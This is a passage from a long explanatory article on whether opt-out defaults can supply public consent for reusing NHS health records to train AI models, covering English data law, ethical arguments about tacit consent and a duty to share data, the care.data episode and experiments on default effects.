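# Opt-out defaults and public consent for reusing health data to train AI

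## How health records are reused and what an opt-out does

Secondary use of a health record is any use other than caring for the patient it describes, such as medical research, planning hospital services or training an AI model. An opt-in rule lets an organization use people's data only if they actively agree, while an opt-out rule lets it use the data unless they actively object. Both rules respect the wishes of anyone who makes a choice, so they differ only in what happens to the data of people who do nothing, which is called the default.

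England has had a central opt-out, the National Data Opt-Out, since 2018. Patients' information can be used for research and planning unless they opt out, and the NHS (National Health Service) tells those who are happy with this that they "do not need to do anything". NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* page lists 3,619,104 opt-outs in November 2024, or 5.40% of people registered with a GP (general practitioner, or family doctor). The other 94.6% must include people who approve, people who don't much mind and people who have never heard of the scheme, but nobody can tell from the register who is in which group.

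### One record, from the surgery to the training run

Janet Ross, an invented patient, is 58 and lives in Leeds. Her GP diagnoses type 2 diabetes and enters a code for it in her record without asking her permission. Staff do not need a patient's consent to record care, according to NHS England's guidance *Consent and confidential patient information* (last revised in May 2026), but the law requires the practice to make available an explanation of why it keeps records and who may see them. The practice is the data controller, the body legally responsible for deciding why and how to use personal data. Its partners decide what to share and are legally accountable for it, according to *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026) by Ali, a trainee GP in London. A Health Bill, not yet law, could change this by giving everyone in England a single patient record that brings their data together (PoliticsHome,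 *The single patient record must have trust built into it from the start*, 2026). Ali expects the single record to shift control from clinicians to politicians.

When Janet's GP refers her to an eye clinic, the GP sends the clinic the relevant part of her record. The law treats her consent as implied, because she would expect the clinic to see it. If she does not want it shared, she has to say so.

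Janet's record next goes into a national dataset, without any action on her part. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service*, a notice of February 2026, lists what practices supply about every registered patient: name, address, NHS number, date of birth and ethnicity, along with coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and vaccinations. NHS England began collecting this data for COVID-19 planning and research. In 2026 the health secretary directed it to supply the same data to studies whose participants have consented. Practices are legally required to hand the data over. NHS England has informed Janet only by publishing a notice.

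She could have stopped the transfer only by lodging a Type 1 opt-out at her practice beforehand. NHS England agreed with the National Data Guardian (an official adviser on patient confidentiality) and two doctors' bodies to leave out patients who had one. As a side effect, if a patient with a Type 1 opt-out later volunteers for a study and signs a form agreeing to share her GP data, this service cannot supply the data because NHS England never collected it.

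Suppose a university team wants to train a model to predict kidney failure in people with diabetes. The team can recruit Janet as a participant and ask for her consent. For a project unconnected with COVID-19, this is the only way to use her GP data from the collection just described. Hospital records are easier to obtain. If the team needs identifiable records and asking everyone is impracticable, it can apply for section 251 support, which is permission under the NHS Act 2006 and regulations of 2002 to use confidential patient information without breaching the duty of confidence. A panel called the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers the application.

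At this point the National Data Opt-Out takes effect. The UK Health Security Agency, which holds public health data, describes the procedure in UKHSA's *Approval standards and guidelines*. It draws up a file of the NHS numbers it wants to release and sends it to an NHS England exchange service. The service compares the file with the central list of people who have opted out, and returns the numbers that remain. The agency then releases only those patients' data, and if more than 20 days go by it runs the check again. Opting out removes the whole record from the release, under NHS Digital's *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document* (2020). (NHS Digital was the national data body, since absorbed into NHS England.)

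The team may also be able to work without identifiers. If the hospital removes them thoroughly enough, the team can use Janet's records without asking her, even if she has opted out. The NHS tells patients this in a short, easily missed passage of *When your choice about sharing data from your health records does not apply*.

According to NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out*, a hospital need not recall data that it disclosed before the patient opted out. If Janet opts out a week after the team receives its file, the team keeps the file. A later section discusses the harder question of what an objection can do about a model that the team has already trained.

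### When a record stops being personal

Whether data protection law applies to health data depends on how thoroughly identifying details have been removed. Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names and other direct identifiers. Whoever holds the key can link the codes back to people, so for that holder the data remain personal and the law applies. Data are anonymous if nobody can reasonably identify a person from them, and the law does not cover anonymous data, as the Society for Computers and Law explains in *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance*. The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

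A file can be hard to classify as personal or anonymous. Suppose the hospital replaces Janet's name with a code, keeps the key, and lets the university team see the coded file. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymisation and pseudonymisation are in vogue*, the ICO has held that such information can be personal when one organisation holds it and anonymous when another does, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, has rejected that possibility.

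Patients in England who opt out still stay in any dataset that meets the ICO's code on anonymisation. NHS Digital's *What are national data opt-outs?* includes in this category both published totals and "de-identified data for limited access". The latter are data that are anonymous for the recipient as long as access controls, contracts and confidentiality agreements keep the risk of re-identification remote. A file with one row per patient could qualify, as could records in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. A developer would want to train a model on this sort of data, and the opt-out may not cover any of it.

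### Two laws and two meanings of consent

Any use of Janet's record has to satisfy two bodies of English law. One is the common law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed case by case. It forbids passing on what a patient has said in confidence without authority, which usually means the patient's consent. Consent can be implied for care but should normally be explicit for anything else. Without consent, the authority can come from section 251 support, a legal requirement or an overriding public interest.

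The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies separately from the law of confidence and defines consent more strictly. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and shown by a clear affirmative act. Implied consent does not qualify. Patients who need treatment are rarely free to refuse the record-keeping that comes with it, so NHS bodies mostly avoid relying on consent under the UK GDPR, as the ICO has strongly recommended. They rely instead on grounds such as a task in the public interest or scientific research. A hospital can therefore ask Janet for consent to satisfy the law of confidence while using her data on a different ground under the UK GDPR. NHS England acknowledges that this "often leads to confusion".

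A right to object is different from either kind of consent. When consent is the legal basis, data may not be used until the person agrees, whereas a right to object applies to a use that is already lawful and continues unless the person finds out about it, objects, and succeeds. *Your right to object*, a page for patients from the local health body NHS Hampshire and Isle of Wight, says that services do not have to ask permission to share data for planning or research, and that patients have a right to object.

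The right to object is also limited. Under the UK GDPR, people must give reasons based on their own situation, and the organisation may refuse if it has compelling grounds, according to the ICO's *Right to object*, which the regulator is reviewing after a change in the law. The right does not apply to research processing that is necessary for a task carried out in the public interest, although the ICO advises organisations to consider such objections on their merits. It also does not apply to processing based on a legal obligation, which is the ground that NHS England cites for collecting Janet's GP data. The National Data Opt-Out covers some of these cases, but it is a policy that exists alongside the statutory right, and organisations still have to provide for both.

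Under broad consent, a person agrees to an area of research, such as diabetes, without knowing the particular studies. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added this to the UK GDPR from February 2026. It is allowed only if the purposes cannot be fully identified when the researchers ask for consent, the request meets recognised ethical standards, and people can agree to only part of the research where the purposes allow. In *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework for life sciences research data?*, Stephenson Harwood expects the change to matter most for biobanks and patient registries.

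The same Act made reuse without consent easier. Scientific research now counts as compatible with the controller's original purpose for collecting the data, if safeguards are in place and the research has its own lawful basis. The research can be commercial and can include technological development. The rule does not cover data first collected on the basis of UK GDPR consent, which generally needs fresh consent for research. Since the NHS seldom relies on that kind of consent, its records are easier to reuse than those of an organisation that does.

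### England's two opt-outs

| | Type 1 opt-out | National Data Opt-Out |
|---|---|---|
| Who records it | The GP practice, from a form that the patient returns | The patient, in the NHS App or online, or staff after a call, email or letter |
| Where it sits | In the GP record | Against the NHS number on the Spine, the NHS's central IT system |
| What it stops | Identifiable information leaving the practice for secondary use | Health and care bodies in England disclosing confidential patient information under section 251 support |
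| What it misses | Data from hospitals and other providers | Collections that the law requires, including those from GP practices |
| Direct care | No effect | No effect |
| Anonymous data | No effect | No effect |
| Legal duty to disclose | Gives way, though NHS England agreed to honour it in the COVID-19 GP collection | Gives way |

Neither opt-out covers everything the other does, so a patient who wants the widest protection needs both. The NHS's *Opt out of sharing your health records* states that a Type 1 opt-out does not stop NHS England from collecting hospital data. The national opt-out does not apply when NHS England requires practices to supply data under section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Type 1 objections and the National Data Opt-Out* presents the Type 1 as the objection that does apply to those collections. However,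 NHS England's own notice makes an exception for legal requirements and attributes the exclusion of Type 1 patients to an agreement, which looks more like a promise than a right.

The national opt-out has a long list of exemptions besides. NHS Digital's *When does a national data opt-out not apply?* begins with explicit consent to a particular study, which overrides the opt-out whichever came first. Controlling communicable disease is exempt. So is an overriding public interest, as when a doctor reports a gunshot wound or a patient who is unfit to drive, and so are court orders, coroners' investigations and other legal demands. The register of cancers and rare diseases has a separate opt-out of its own. The Confidentiality Advisory Group can also advise, in exceptional cases, that the opt-out should not apply to a use with section 251 support, according to NHS Digital's *When does a national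 data opt-out apply?*

Whether the national opt-out applies depends on the legal route used to share the data, and patients are unlikely to think in those terms. Janet might object to commercial research but not to university research, or to AI but not to statistics, and the opt-out cannot express either preference. If two teams used her hospital record for the same research, one with section 251 support and the other with the identifiers removed, her opt-out would apply only to the first team. Staff who handle these choices also struggle with them. NHS Digital's *What we discovered when designing an opt-out service* reports that a third of GP practice staff in a survey did not know what a Type 1 opt-out was.

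### How training a model differs from making a table

A statistical table and a trained model both start from many records, but they differ in what they retain of each one. To make a table, an analyst counts records. Janet adds one to the cell for women in their fifties with type 2 diabetes, and if the cell is large, nobody can find her in it. To train a model, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what happened to the patients and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) to reduce the error. The weights can retain traces of the training data, and no one can confirm by reading them that none of Janet's data remains. Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* reports the European Data Protection Board's view that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. A model counts as anonymous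 only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them by querying it, is insignificant. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls this test a high bar. The board's opinion guides EU regulators, not British ones, but under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, processing is "statistical" only if it yields aggregate data that are not personal, and only if the controller does not use the data or the result to support decisions about the people whose data went in. A table of diabetes cases easily meets this definition. A model that a hospital will use on its own patients, possibly including Janet, probably does not, so its developers would have to rely on the provisions for research.

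### The question

Even if all of this is lawful, Janet may feel cheated when she learns of it. An activity can be legal and still lack public acceptance, known as social licence. Using her record without her explicit consent might be legitimate if she had a real chance to refuse, if information about the use actually reached her, if the purpose was worthwhile, or if she trusted whoever holds the data, but perhaps only explicit consent would make it legitimate.

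Ethical and legal argument can establish what silence would have to mean to count as consent, but not how many patients know they have a choice. Experiments can measure how much a default changes people's choices, but a large effect could reflect indifference or ignorance. Field studies provide consent rates (the share of people asked whose data researchers may then use under a given procedure) and evidence of consent bias (the systematic difference between those people and the whole population). These studies show how much data is lost by asking, but not whether that loss excuses not asking. The history of national schemes, in England and under the EU's new European Health Data Space, shows what people do once they find out about a scheme, although politics and press coverage also affect their reactions. Surveys mostly reach people who have given the matter little thought, while citizens'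 juries give people time to think, after which they are no longer typical of the public. Past AI projects show what developers and health bodies asked of patients in practice, and technical work on trained models shows the limits of what patients can truthfully be promised about any opt-out. Comparisons of custodians, the bodies that hold the records and decide who may use them and on what terms, help to judge whether good stewardship can make up for not asking patients.

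## Whether silence can count as consent: the ethical and legal arguments

Janet Ross has never opted out. Someone defending the use of her record might claim that she agreed by keeping quiet, which philosophers call tacit consent, or that she would agree if asked, which is hypothetical consent. "Presumed consent", a common label for opt-out schemes, blurs the two, because it uses a guess about what she thinks as grounds for treating her as having agreed. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, objects that consent is an act rather than an attitude, so nobody can presume it. A guess that is right about most patients will also be wrong about the few who would refuse, whom a consent rule exists to protect. Hypothetical consent may help predict whether patients will tolerate a scheme, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use their records.

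Tacit consent is the more serious candidate, because it is supposed to be real consent that happens to involve no words or signature.

### When silence is an answer

In an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, which Edward retells, the chair of a board moves the next meeting to Tuesday at 8 am, says that attendance is mandatory and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the board has agreed. IAPSS's *tacit consent individual will and political obligation*, from an association of political science students, and *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* set out Simmons's conditions for treating such silence as consent. The members must know that the situation calls for their consent, how to object and when the period for objecting ends. That period must be reasonable and definite. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and the consequences for those who object must not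 be terrible. For example, silence would not show consent if members had to cut off an arm at the elbow to object.

The argument for opt-outs then needs only two premises, that silence under these conditions is consent and that patients are under these conditions. The first is plausible. The second is a factual claim, and for the National Data Opt-Out it is only partly true. Refusing has no effect on Janet's care, and she can do it in the NHS App. But the NHS informs patients largely by publishing notices, so nobody has asked her a question that her silence could answer. There is also no closing date for refusing. A team that has already received her data may keep it, so she has to refuse before a release to keep her data out of it, and nobody tells her the date.

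Better notice could strengthen the case for treating silence as consent. In *Opt‐out, mandated choice and informed consent* (2023), Saunders proposes writing to every individual about organ donation, with clear information and a form. Those willing to donate do nothing, and those unwilling return the form. Saunders compares this with mandated choice, which legally requires everyone to answer yes or no. A person who wants to refuse has to do the same thing under either system, and both depend on an informed public. So if a public education campaign could make mandated choice legitimate, it could do the same for an opt-out.

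Critics reply that silence is poor evidence of consent, because patients may not have opened the letter or may have misunderstood it. MacKay, a philosopher of public policy, accepts that implicit consent can be valid but thinks it needs a further condition about understanding, according to Saunders's response, *Understanding (and) consent*. A patient might know that an opt-out exists without realising that the NHS will treat inaction as consent. Saunders answers that the same doubt would undermine mandated choice, because a government can't fairly punish people for ignoring a question they never noticed. That is a good answer to supporters of mandated choice but a much weaker one to supporters of opt-in, because under opt-in a patient who misses the letter loses nothing and the record stays where it is.

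Organ donation also differs from the reuse of health records in two ways. Some people object that an opt-out makes them act to protect their own bodies, and Saunders replies that somebody has to do something with a corpse. That reply doesn't apply to a GP record, which can stay at the surgery. Organ donation also happens once, for a purpose everyone understands, whereas a record can supply many projects over decades. Tacit consent to secondary use would therefore require telling patients about the main kinds of use, and telling them again when those changed.

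### Why data protection law asks for an act

A stricter view holds that silence can never be consent, because consenting means giving permission, and that requires an act. An opt-out therefore gives patients only a chance to object. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK version also require an act for consent. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, quote the EU regulation's requirement of "a clear affirmative act" and add that an organisation needs consent for each purpose and that people may withdraw it at any time.

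One objection is that this definition applies to only one body of law. Under the English law of confidence, Janet's silence counts as consent when her GP refers her to the eye clinic. Passive consent can also be informed, and an affirmative act does not guarantee a considered choice. Saunders points to the boxes people tick to accept website cookies or software licences they have not read.

But the referral works as implied consent because Janet is in the room, hears the plan and can say no on the spot, which puts her close to the position of Simmons's board members. She is far from that position when a university applies for her hospital record. An act also has some value as evidence, and Saunders grants that someone who returns a form must at least know that something was required. The legal rule is perhaps best understood as a rule about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. If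 the organisation that wants the data could infer agreement from silence, it would be judging its own efforts to inform people, and patients would bear the consequences of its errors. It is therefore reasonable for the law not to let data users decide when silence is consent, even though it sometimes may be.

If an opt-out is only a right to object, it matters how secure that right is. Under care.data, an earlier English scheme for collecting GP records, it was not secure. Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues (2015), in *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection*, note that the Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave patients no opt-out. The health secretary offered one, which a minister could have withdrawn, and the data protection regulator said that it could not regulate the offer. Even a secure right to object to a practice does not show that the practice was justified to begin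 with. Anyone who takes the strict view of consent and still wants to use the records needs some other justification.

### Agreeing to research without knowing the uses

Asking Janet outright would still leave some difficulties. Suppose she signs a form agreeing to "research", and a team uses her record to train a general-purpose model, which other developers can adapt to tasks nobody has yet thought of. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, call this the scope problem. People can agree to the use of their data in training, but they cannot foresee what the model will produce. For example, an actor might record their voice for audiobooks, and the resulting model could later be used to generate political endorsements in that voice. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a temporality problem, which is that the model persists and changes after the person has agreed, and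 withdrawing consent does not remove the data's influence from it.

*The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 publications on training AI with patient records, and most of them described difficulties with consent. One difficulty was that a model can come to be used in ways patients could not have anticipated. At workshops the team ran in the Netherlands, patients, clinicians and developers discussed letting patients choose which parts of their records researchers could use, but feared that repeated requests would wear patients out.

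If the scope problem invalidates consent to AI training, it may also invalidate consent to ordinary research, which has never covered what people later do with the findings. A volunteer in a diabetes study, for example, cannot stop an insurer from reading the published paper. The voice example also depends on imitating a particular person, Janet, and a model that predicts kidney failure does not imitate anyone.

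Still, unlike a finding, a model may retain traces of the records, and its owner decides who can use it and for what. Consent to research can plausibly cover building and testing a general-purpose model, if the consent form describes one. But it seems unlikely to cover every product later built on the model, such as a tool for pricing insurance. Either someone must remain answerable for those later uses, or the developers must go back to patients and ask for consent. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, favours letting people give broad consent to some categories of research and decide case by case on others, which would at least let Janet treat general-purpose models as a separate category.

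An opt-out is a weaker basis for using data than explicit consent. People who stay silent cannot have authorised more than they would have by agreeing to the same description. If "research and planning" is too vague for a signed consent form to cover training a general-purpose model, an opt-out with that wording doesn't cover it either.

### The duty to contribute

A different defence gives up on consent. In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, Saunders borrows an idea from the political philosopher David Estlund: when it would be wrong to withhold consent, the lack of consent loses its moral force. For health records, the claim would be that patients ought to say yes, so nobody needs to ask them. Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, reach a similar conclusion in roughly these steps:

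1. People have a duty to contribute to medical research.
2. Letting researchers use a record is a light way to contribute. It leaves the patient's body alone and does not change the course of the patient's life, and good security keeps the risk of a leak low.
3. Records from a public health system are a public resource, because public money helped to produce them and they can answer questions that matter to everyone.
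4. The state may enforce so light a duty when the research serves the public good.

Ballantyne and Schaefer would let researchers use identifiable records without consent even where asking for it would be practicable. In England, section 251 support depends partly on showing that asking is not practicable. Ballantyne and Schaefer would drop that test and have reviewers examine the study's public good instead. They would also require strong data security, the removal of identifiers as far as possible, a searchable public list of approved studies, and published minutes of decisions to approve or refuse studies.

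They do not defend the first premise, which they take from other writers. One argument for it appeals to fairness. Janet takes diabetes drugs whose development relied on earlier patients, so she is a free rider if she withholds her own data. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, appeal instead to a duty of rescue, which requires people to do what burdens them little and benefits others greatly. Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of a health record breach in the United States at 0.02% per person. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, compares this with their figure of 0.7% for being injured in traffic. The breach figure counts only incidents that affected at least 500 people, so it leaves out smaller leaks.

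Ploug makes the fullest case against the duty. Most people accept some duty to help others, but philosophers call it an imperfect duty, meaning that each person can choose how to fulfil it. Janet could give blood or donate to famine relief, and either might prevent harm more surely than sharing her record would. Ploug considers taxes a poor comparison because a health record, unlike money, reveals a great deal about the person who gives it. The harms also go beyond leaks. In several studies, between 12% and 15% of patients had withheld information from health staff because of privacy concerns. Research can also harm people without exposing anyone's record. Ploug cites a study that estimated the extra yearly healthcare cost of people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 at about €1,400 each, a figure that could increase hostility towards them.

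Ploug's first argument is stronger against the rescue version than against the free-rider version. If Janet has drawn on a common stock of medical knowledge, her freedom to choose her good deeds does not settle what she owes in return. Ballantyne and Schaefer add that taxes alone cannot meet this obligation, because research needs data about people as well as funding. The obesity example is also a weak reason for individual consent. Refusing would not protect an obese patient from the study's effects, since the researchers could publish the same average without that patient's record. Ploug replies that people who are asked can press for a redesign, start a public debate and urge others to refuse. They can, but this seems to support giving the public a say over research more than it supports asking each person for consent.

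A patient's objection to the purpose is harder to answer. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, James, with a history of body dysmorphia. A hospital uses his data to train a system that scores people's attractiveness before and after nose surgery. His records never leave the hospital, because the developers use federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own data and shares only the model updates. James still feels exploited, and complicit in something he thinks made him ill. Under Premise 2, the use counts as light because it doesn't touch his body or leak his secrets, but his complaint is about what the data is used for. The paper, which Ballantyne co-wrote, says only that a duty might weaken the need for consent where research is low risk, protects privacy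 and serves the public interest.

The argument that patients have a duty to share their data is also an odd defence of an opt-out. If that duty is enforceable, a patient's objection should count for no more than an objection to jury service. A government that accepts the argument but still lets patients refuse must have another reason, most likely to keep the public's trust. Ballantyne and Schaefer call the possible loss of public trust the most significant barrier to their proposal, and they want legislation and open debate before anyone adopts it.

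### Whether the duty extends to companies

For research without consent, Ballantyne and Schaefer require at minimum that sponsors not censor publications and that nobody patent or commercialise the results. A company that trained a diagnostic model on NHS records and sold it would fail the second requirement. Under these requirements, their duty argument does not cover most commercial AI development. English law is more permissive about commercial research.

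The ban on commercialising results may be too strict. Before a model can help patients, someone has to turn it into a product, get it approved and maintain it, and often a company does this. Applied consistently, the ban would also rule out the development of most new drugs. *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships* describes a looser rule, under which companies have a right to do research and seek profit but no right to patient data. The main reason for giving them access is public benefit.

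If public benefit is the test, the terms of the deal are important, because Janet's supposed duty is to other patients. *Talking Ethics Early in Health Data Public Private Partnerships* points out that companies often gain their advantage by keeping data exclusive, whereas a public good should be open to all. If a hospital gives one firm exclusive access and the firm then charges more than the NHS can afford, few patients gain from Janet's data. The case for a duty is stronger if the NHS gets the product cheaply and other researchers can use the same data. Commercial involvement therefore weakens the argument without defeating it, because the company and the health service then have to demonstrate the benefit.

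Müller finds a further weakness when the data is used to train AI. The argument assumes that risks are small and benefits widely shared, but a biased model can treat some groups unjustly, and people who lose trust may avoid treatment. Müller acknowledges that refusals can make the bias worse, because models often work badly for groups missing from the training data. People in those groups therefore have a reason to contribute, but no assurance that the finished model will work for them.

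### Why legal authority was not enough for care.data

Another approach bases legitimacy on public acceptance. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) takes the idea of a social licence partly from mining, where a company with every permit it needs can still face costly resistance if local people think it is behaving badly. The paper applies the idea to care.data, which NHS England suspended in February 2014, within weeks of starting to publicise it. Although the scheme had legal authority, the paper argues that it failed to win a social licence.

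One problem with care.data was a lack of what some researchers call warrants of trust, the signs that an activity is safe and respectable. Volunteers in medical studies rarely rely on the details of an information sheet, but being handed one by a known institution reassures them. The care.data leaflet was addressed to households and looked like junk mail. It explained the benefits but not the risks, and had no opt-out form.

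The second was a break with patients' expectation that their GP will keep what they confide within their care. Monthly extraction to a national body did not fit that expectation, whatever the statute allowed.

The third was doubt about whether the scheme served the public. Care.data had six official aims, and the only one that mentioned research tied it to economic growth. It was unclear which companies would get the data and on what terms, so patients who would freely give their data to help other patients had reason to wonder who else would benefit.

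Carter and colleagues suggest that a lack of detailed awareness might have mattered little if the grounds for trusting the scheme had been sound. For those who rely on tacit consent, however, a patient who trusts the scheme but knows nothing about it has not consented. Both views could be right if they describe different things. Trust may be enough to make a practice acceptable to the public, but it does not mean that a patient who was unaware of the practice agreed to it.

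A practice can have social licence and still be wrong, because a majority may accept something that wrongs a minority, and people may trust an institution that does not deserve it. Acceptance is also hard to observe in advance. Carter and colleagues gave their three reasons after the suspension, when they already knew the outcome. People do not protest against a scheme they have never heard of, so a lack of protest does not show that the country accepts it, just as Janet's silence does not show that she consents.

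Carter and colleagues argue that a social licence requires more than silence. It needs reciprocity, beginning with real two-way communication, as well as protection against exploitation and service to the public good under governance that can hold data users to account. Reasonable citizens should be able to see both the result and how officials reached it as defensible, even if they disagree. Publicising a decision already taken is not enough. Carter and colleagues point to Scotland, where a health informatics programme built on public engagement and chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation according to each project's risks. This shows that an alternative existed, although Scotland differs from England in too many ways for the comparison to be a clean test.

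An opt-out can supply part of what social licence lacks by protecting people who object to a practice that most others accept. This is probably the most defensible account of England's arrangement. Janet has not consented, but using her record may still be legitimate if the public accepts the practice for good reasons and she has a real chance to refuse. The NHS would have to show both, and it could not cite the number of people who have not opted out as proof of either.

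### Conditions that evidence can test

The arguments differ on what makes secondary use of health data legitimate, but they all rest on facts about how a scheme works. They imply six conditions, each specific enough that a scheme could fail to meet it.

1. Awareness. Patients know that organisations use records for purposes other than care, and that they can refuse. The evidence has to come from patients, because a published notice shows only that someone wrote it.
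2. Ease of refusal. A patient who wants to refuse can do so quickly and without specialist knowledge, and it makes no difference to their care.
3. Refusals honoured. An objection stops the uses that the patient would reasonably think it stops, and no official can quietly withdraw it.
4. Purpose within expectations. Patients who learned of a particular use would not be surprised or feel, like James, that someone had enlisted them in a cause they reject.
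5. Public benefit. Patients gain from the results on terms that outsiders can check, especially where a company profits.
6. An accountable custodian. An identifiable body decides who gets the data, publishes its decisions and answers for misuse, including the later uses of any model trained on the records.

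## Experiments on how much the default decides

Researchers test the effect of defaults by giving similar groups the same choice with different defaults. If everyone who disliked the default changed it, opt-in and opt-out schemes would end up with the same people in them. In the best-known test, in 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new US state and had to confirm or change their organ donor status. Changing it took one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate.

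Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting donors in opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in opt-out countries. But the opt-out figures include everyone who had not refused, even people who had never heard of the rule. Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had about 16% more donors per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a later review, treats presumed consent as one influence among many and recommends that governments also invest in transplant services.

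Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the online experiment with 1,446 Americans and found the same effect, but much smaller. 62.5% became donors under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% with no default. Switching from opt-in to opt-out therefore raised the share of donors by 11 percentage points, compared with 40 in the original experiment.

Across many kinds of choice, the average effect lies between those two figures. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely, and little of the variation was due to chance. Opt-out clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and lowered it in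 two. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. The 27-point average is therefore not a reliable forecast for a health data scheme.

### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations for why defaults influence choices: ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort. A patient can stay in the NHS's datasets by doing nothing, but has to find and complete the opt-out to leave. Endorsement means that people take the default as advice. If the NHS shares patients' records unless they object, they may infer that the NHS thinks sharing is sensible. Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

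Two raters scored each experiment for how strongly its design was likely to trigger each explanation. Experiments with higher scores for endorsement and endowment had larger effects, while scores for ease were unrelated to the size of the effect. This is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the raters worked from descriptions and few of the experiments varied the effort. Governments do vary how much effort opting out takes. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

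Which explanation is right matters for consent. A patient who stays in a scheme to avoid the bother of leaving has not agreed to anything, while one who notices the choice and follows what looks like the NHS's advice has come closer to agreeing. A patient who has never heard of the opt-out is included automatically, without being influenced by any advice. Most experiments present the choice to every participant, so they mainly measure how defaults affect people who know they have a choice, whereas a national scheme also covers people who don't know.

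Warning people about a default does not seem to weaken its effect on their choices. Researchers reported in Medical Xpress (2017) that telling some participants what a default was for and how it might influence them changed those participants' attitudes but not their decisions. A franker notice about an opt-out would treat patients with more respect, but their failure to opt out might still be no better a guide to what they want.

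### Whether defaults survive the dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Other researchers objected that publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, had inflated this average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) put the corrected average at 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reported averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 from three other corrections.

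Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging*, a blog post of September 2026, points out that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. Since 91% of the published results are positive, this assumption implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges do little and a few do a lot. Looking only at positive results, the post estimates a corrected average of 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair criticism of the claim that no evidence remains. But an average that leaves out the negative results is almost bound to be positive, so a health service can't use it to predict the effect of a new nudge.

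Defaults have fared better in the dispute than most nudges. Szaszi and colleagues name them as an exception, citing the review by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Both teams used trim and fill, a correction that estimates which results are missing and adds them back. It cut the average effect for nudges in general from 0.43 to 0.08, but raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80. In the analysis by Maier and colleagues, however, the average for the group of nudges that includes defaults fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the data left it unclear whether the true average was zero. That group also contains other nudges, so the result doesn't settle the matter for defaults.

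The 2023 replication is better evidence than any of these corrections, because Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plans in advance and also published the results they failed to replicate. One was a 2002 experiment that found a large default effect on whether people agreed to hear about future health surveys. In the replication, 61.1% agreed under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. Defaults often matter, but not always, so their effect on decisions about health records has to be measured directly.

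### A trial with children's health records

The closest experiment took place at a hospital in Adelaide, Australia, in 2009. *Postmarketing Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Data Linkage* (Berry, 2013) describes how researchers randomly divided 1,129 families with newborns into two groups. Every family received a letter from a paediatrician, a two-page leaflet and a reply-paid form. The letter asked for permission to link the baby's vaccination record with any hospital visits in the following month, to check for side effects. In one group the researchers would link the records only if parents opted in, and in the other they would link them unless parents opted out. Parents had four weeks to reply by form, phone or email. They got no reminder and did not know that the researchers were comparing two ways of asking.

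Of the 564 families in the opt-in group, 120 (21.3%) agreed. Of the 565 in the opt-out group, 25 (4.4%) refused, which left 95.6% in the study. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a later review of 15 studies on reusing health records, found no other study that had tried both procedures.

The two results together show how many families the default decided for. Since the team assigned families at random, the groups should be alike, and about 21.3% of either group would have opted in if given the opt-in form. Likewise, about 4.4% of either group would have opted out if given the opt-out form. Suppose that nobody would have done both, saying yes on one form and no on the other. Then:

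100% − 21.3% − 4.4% = 74.3%

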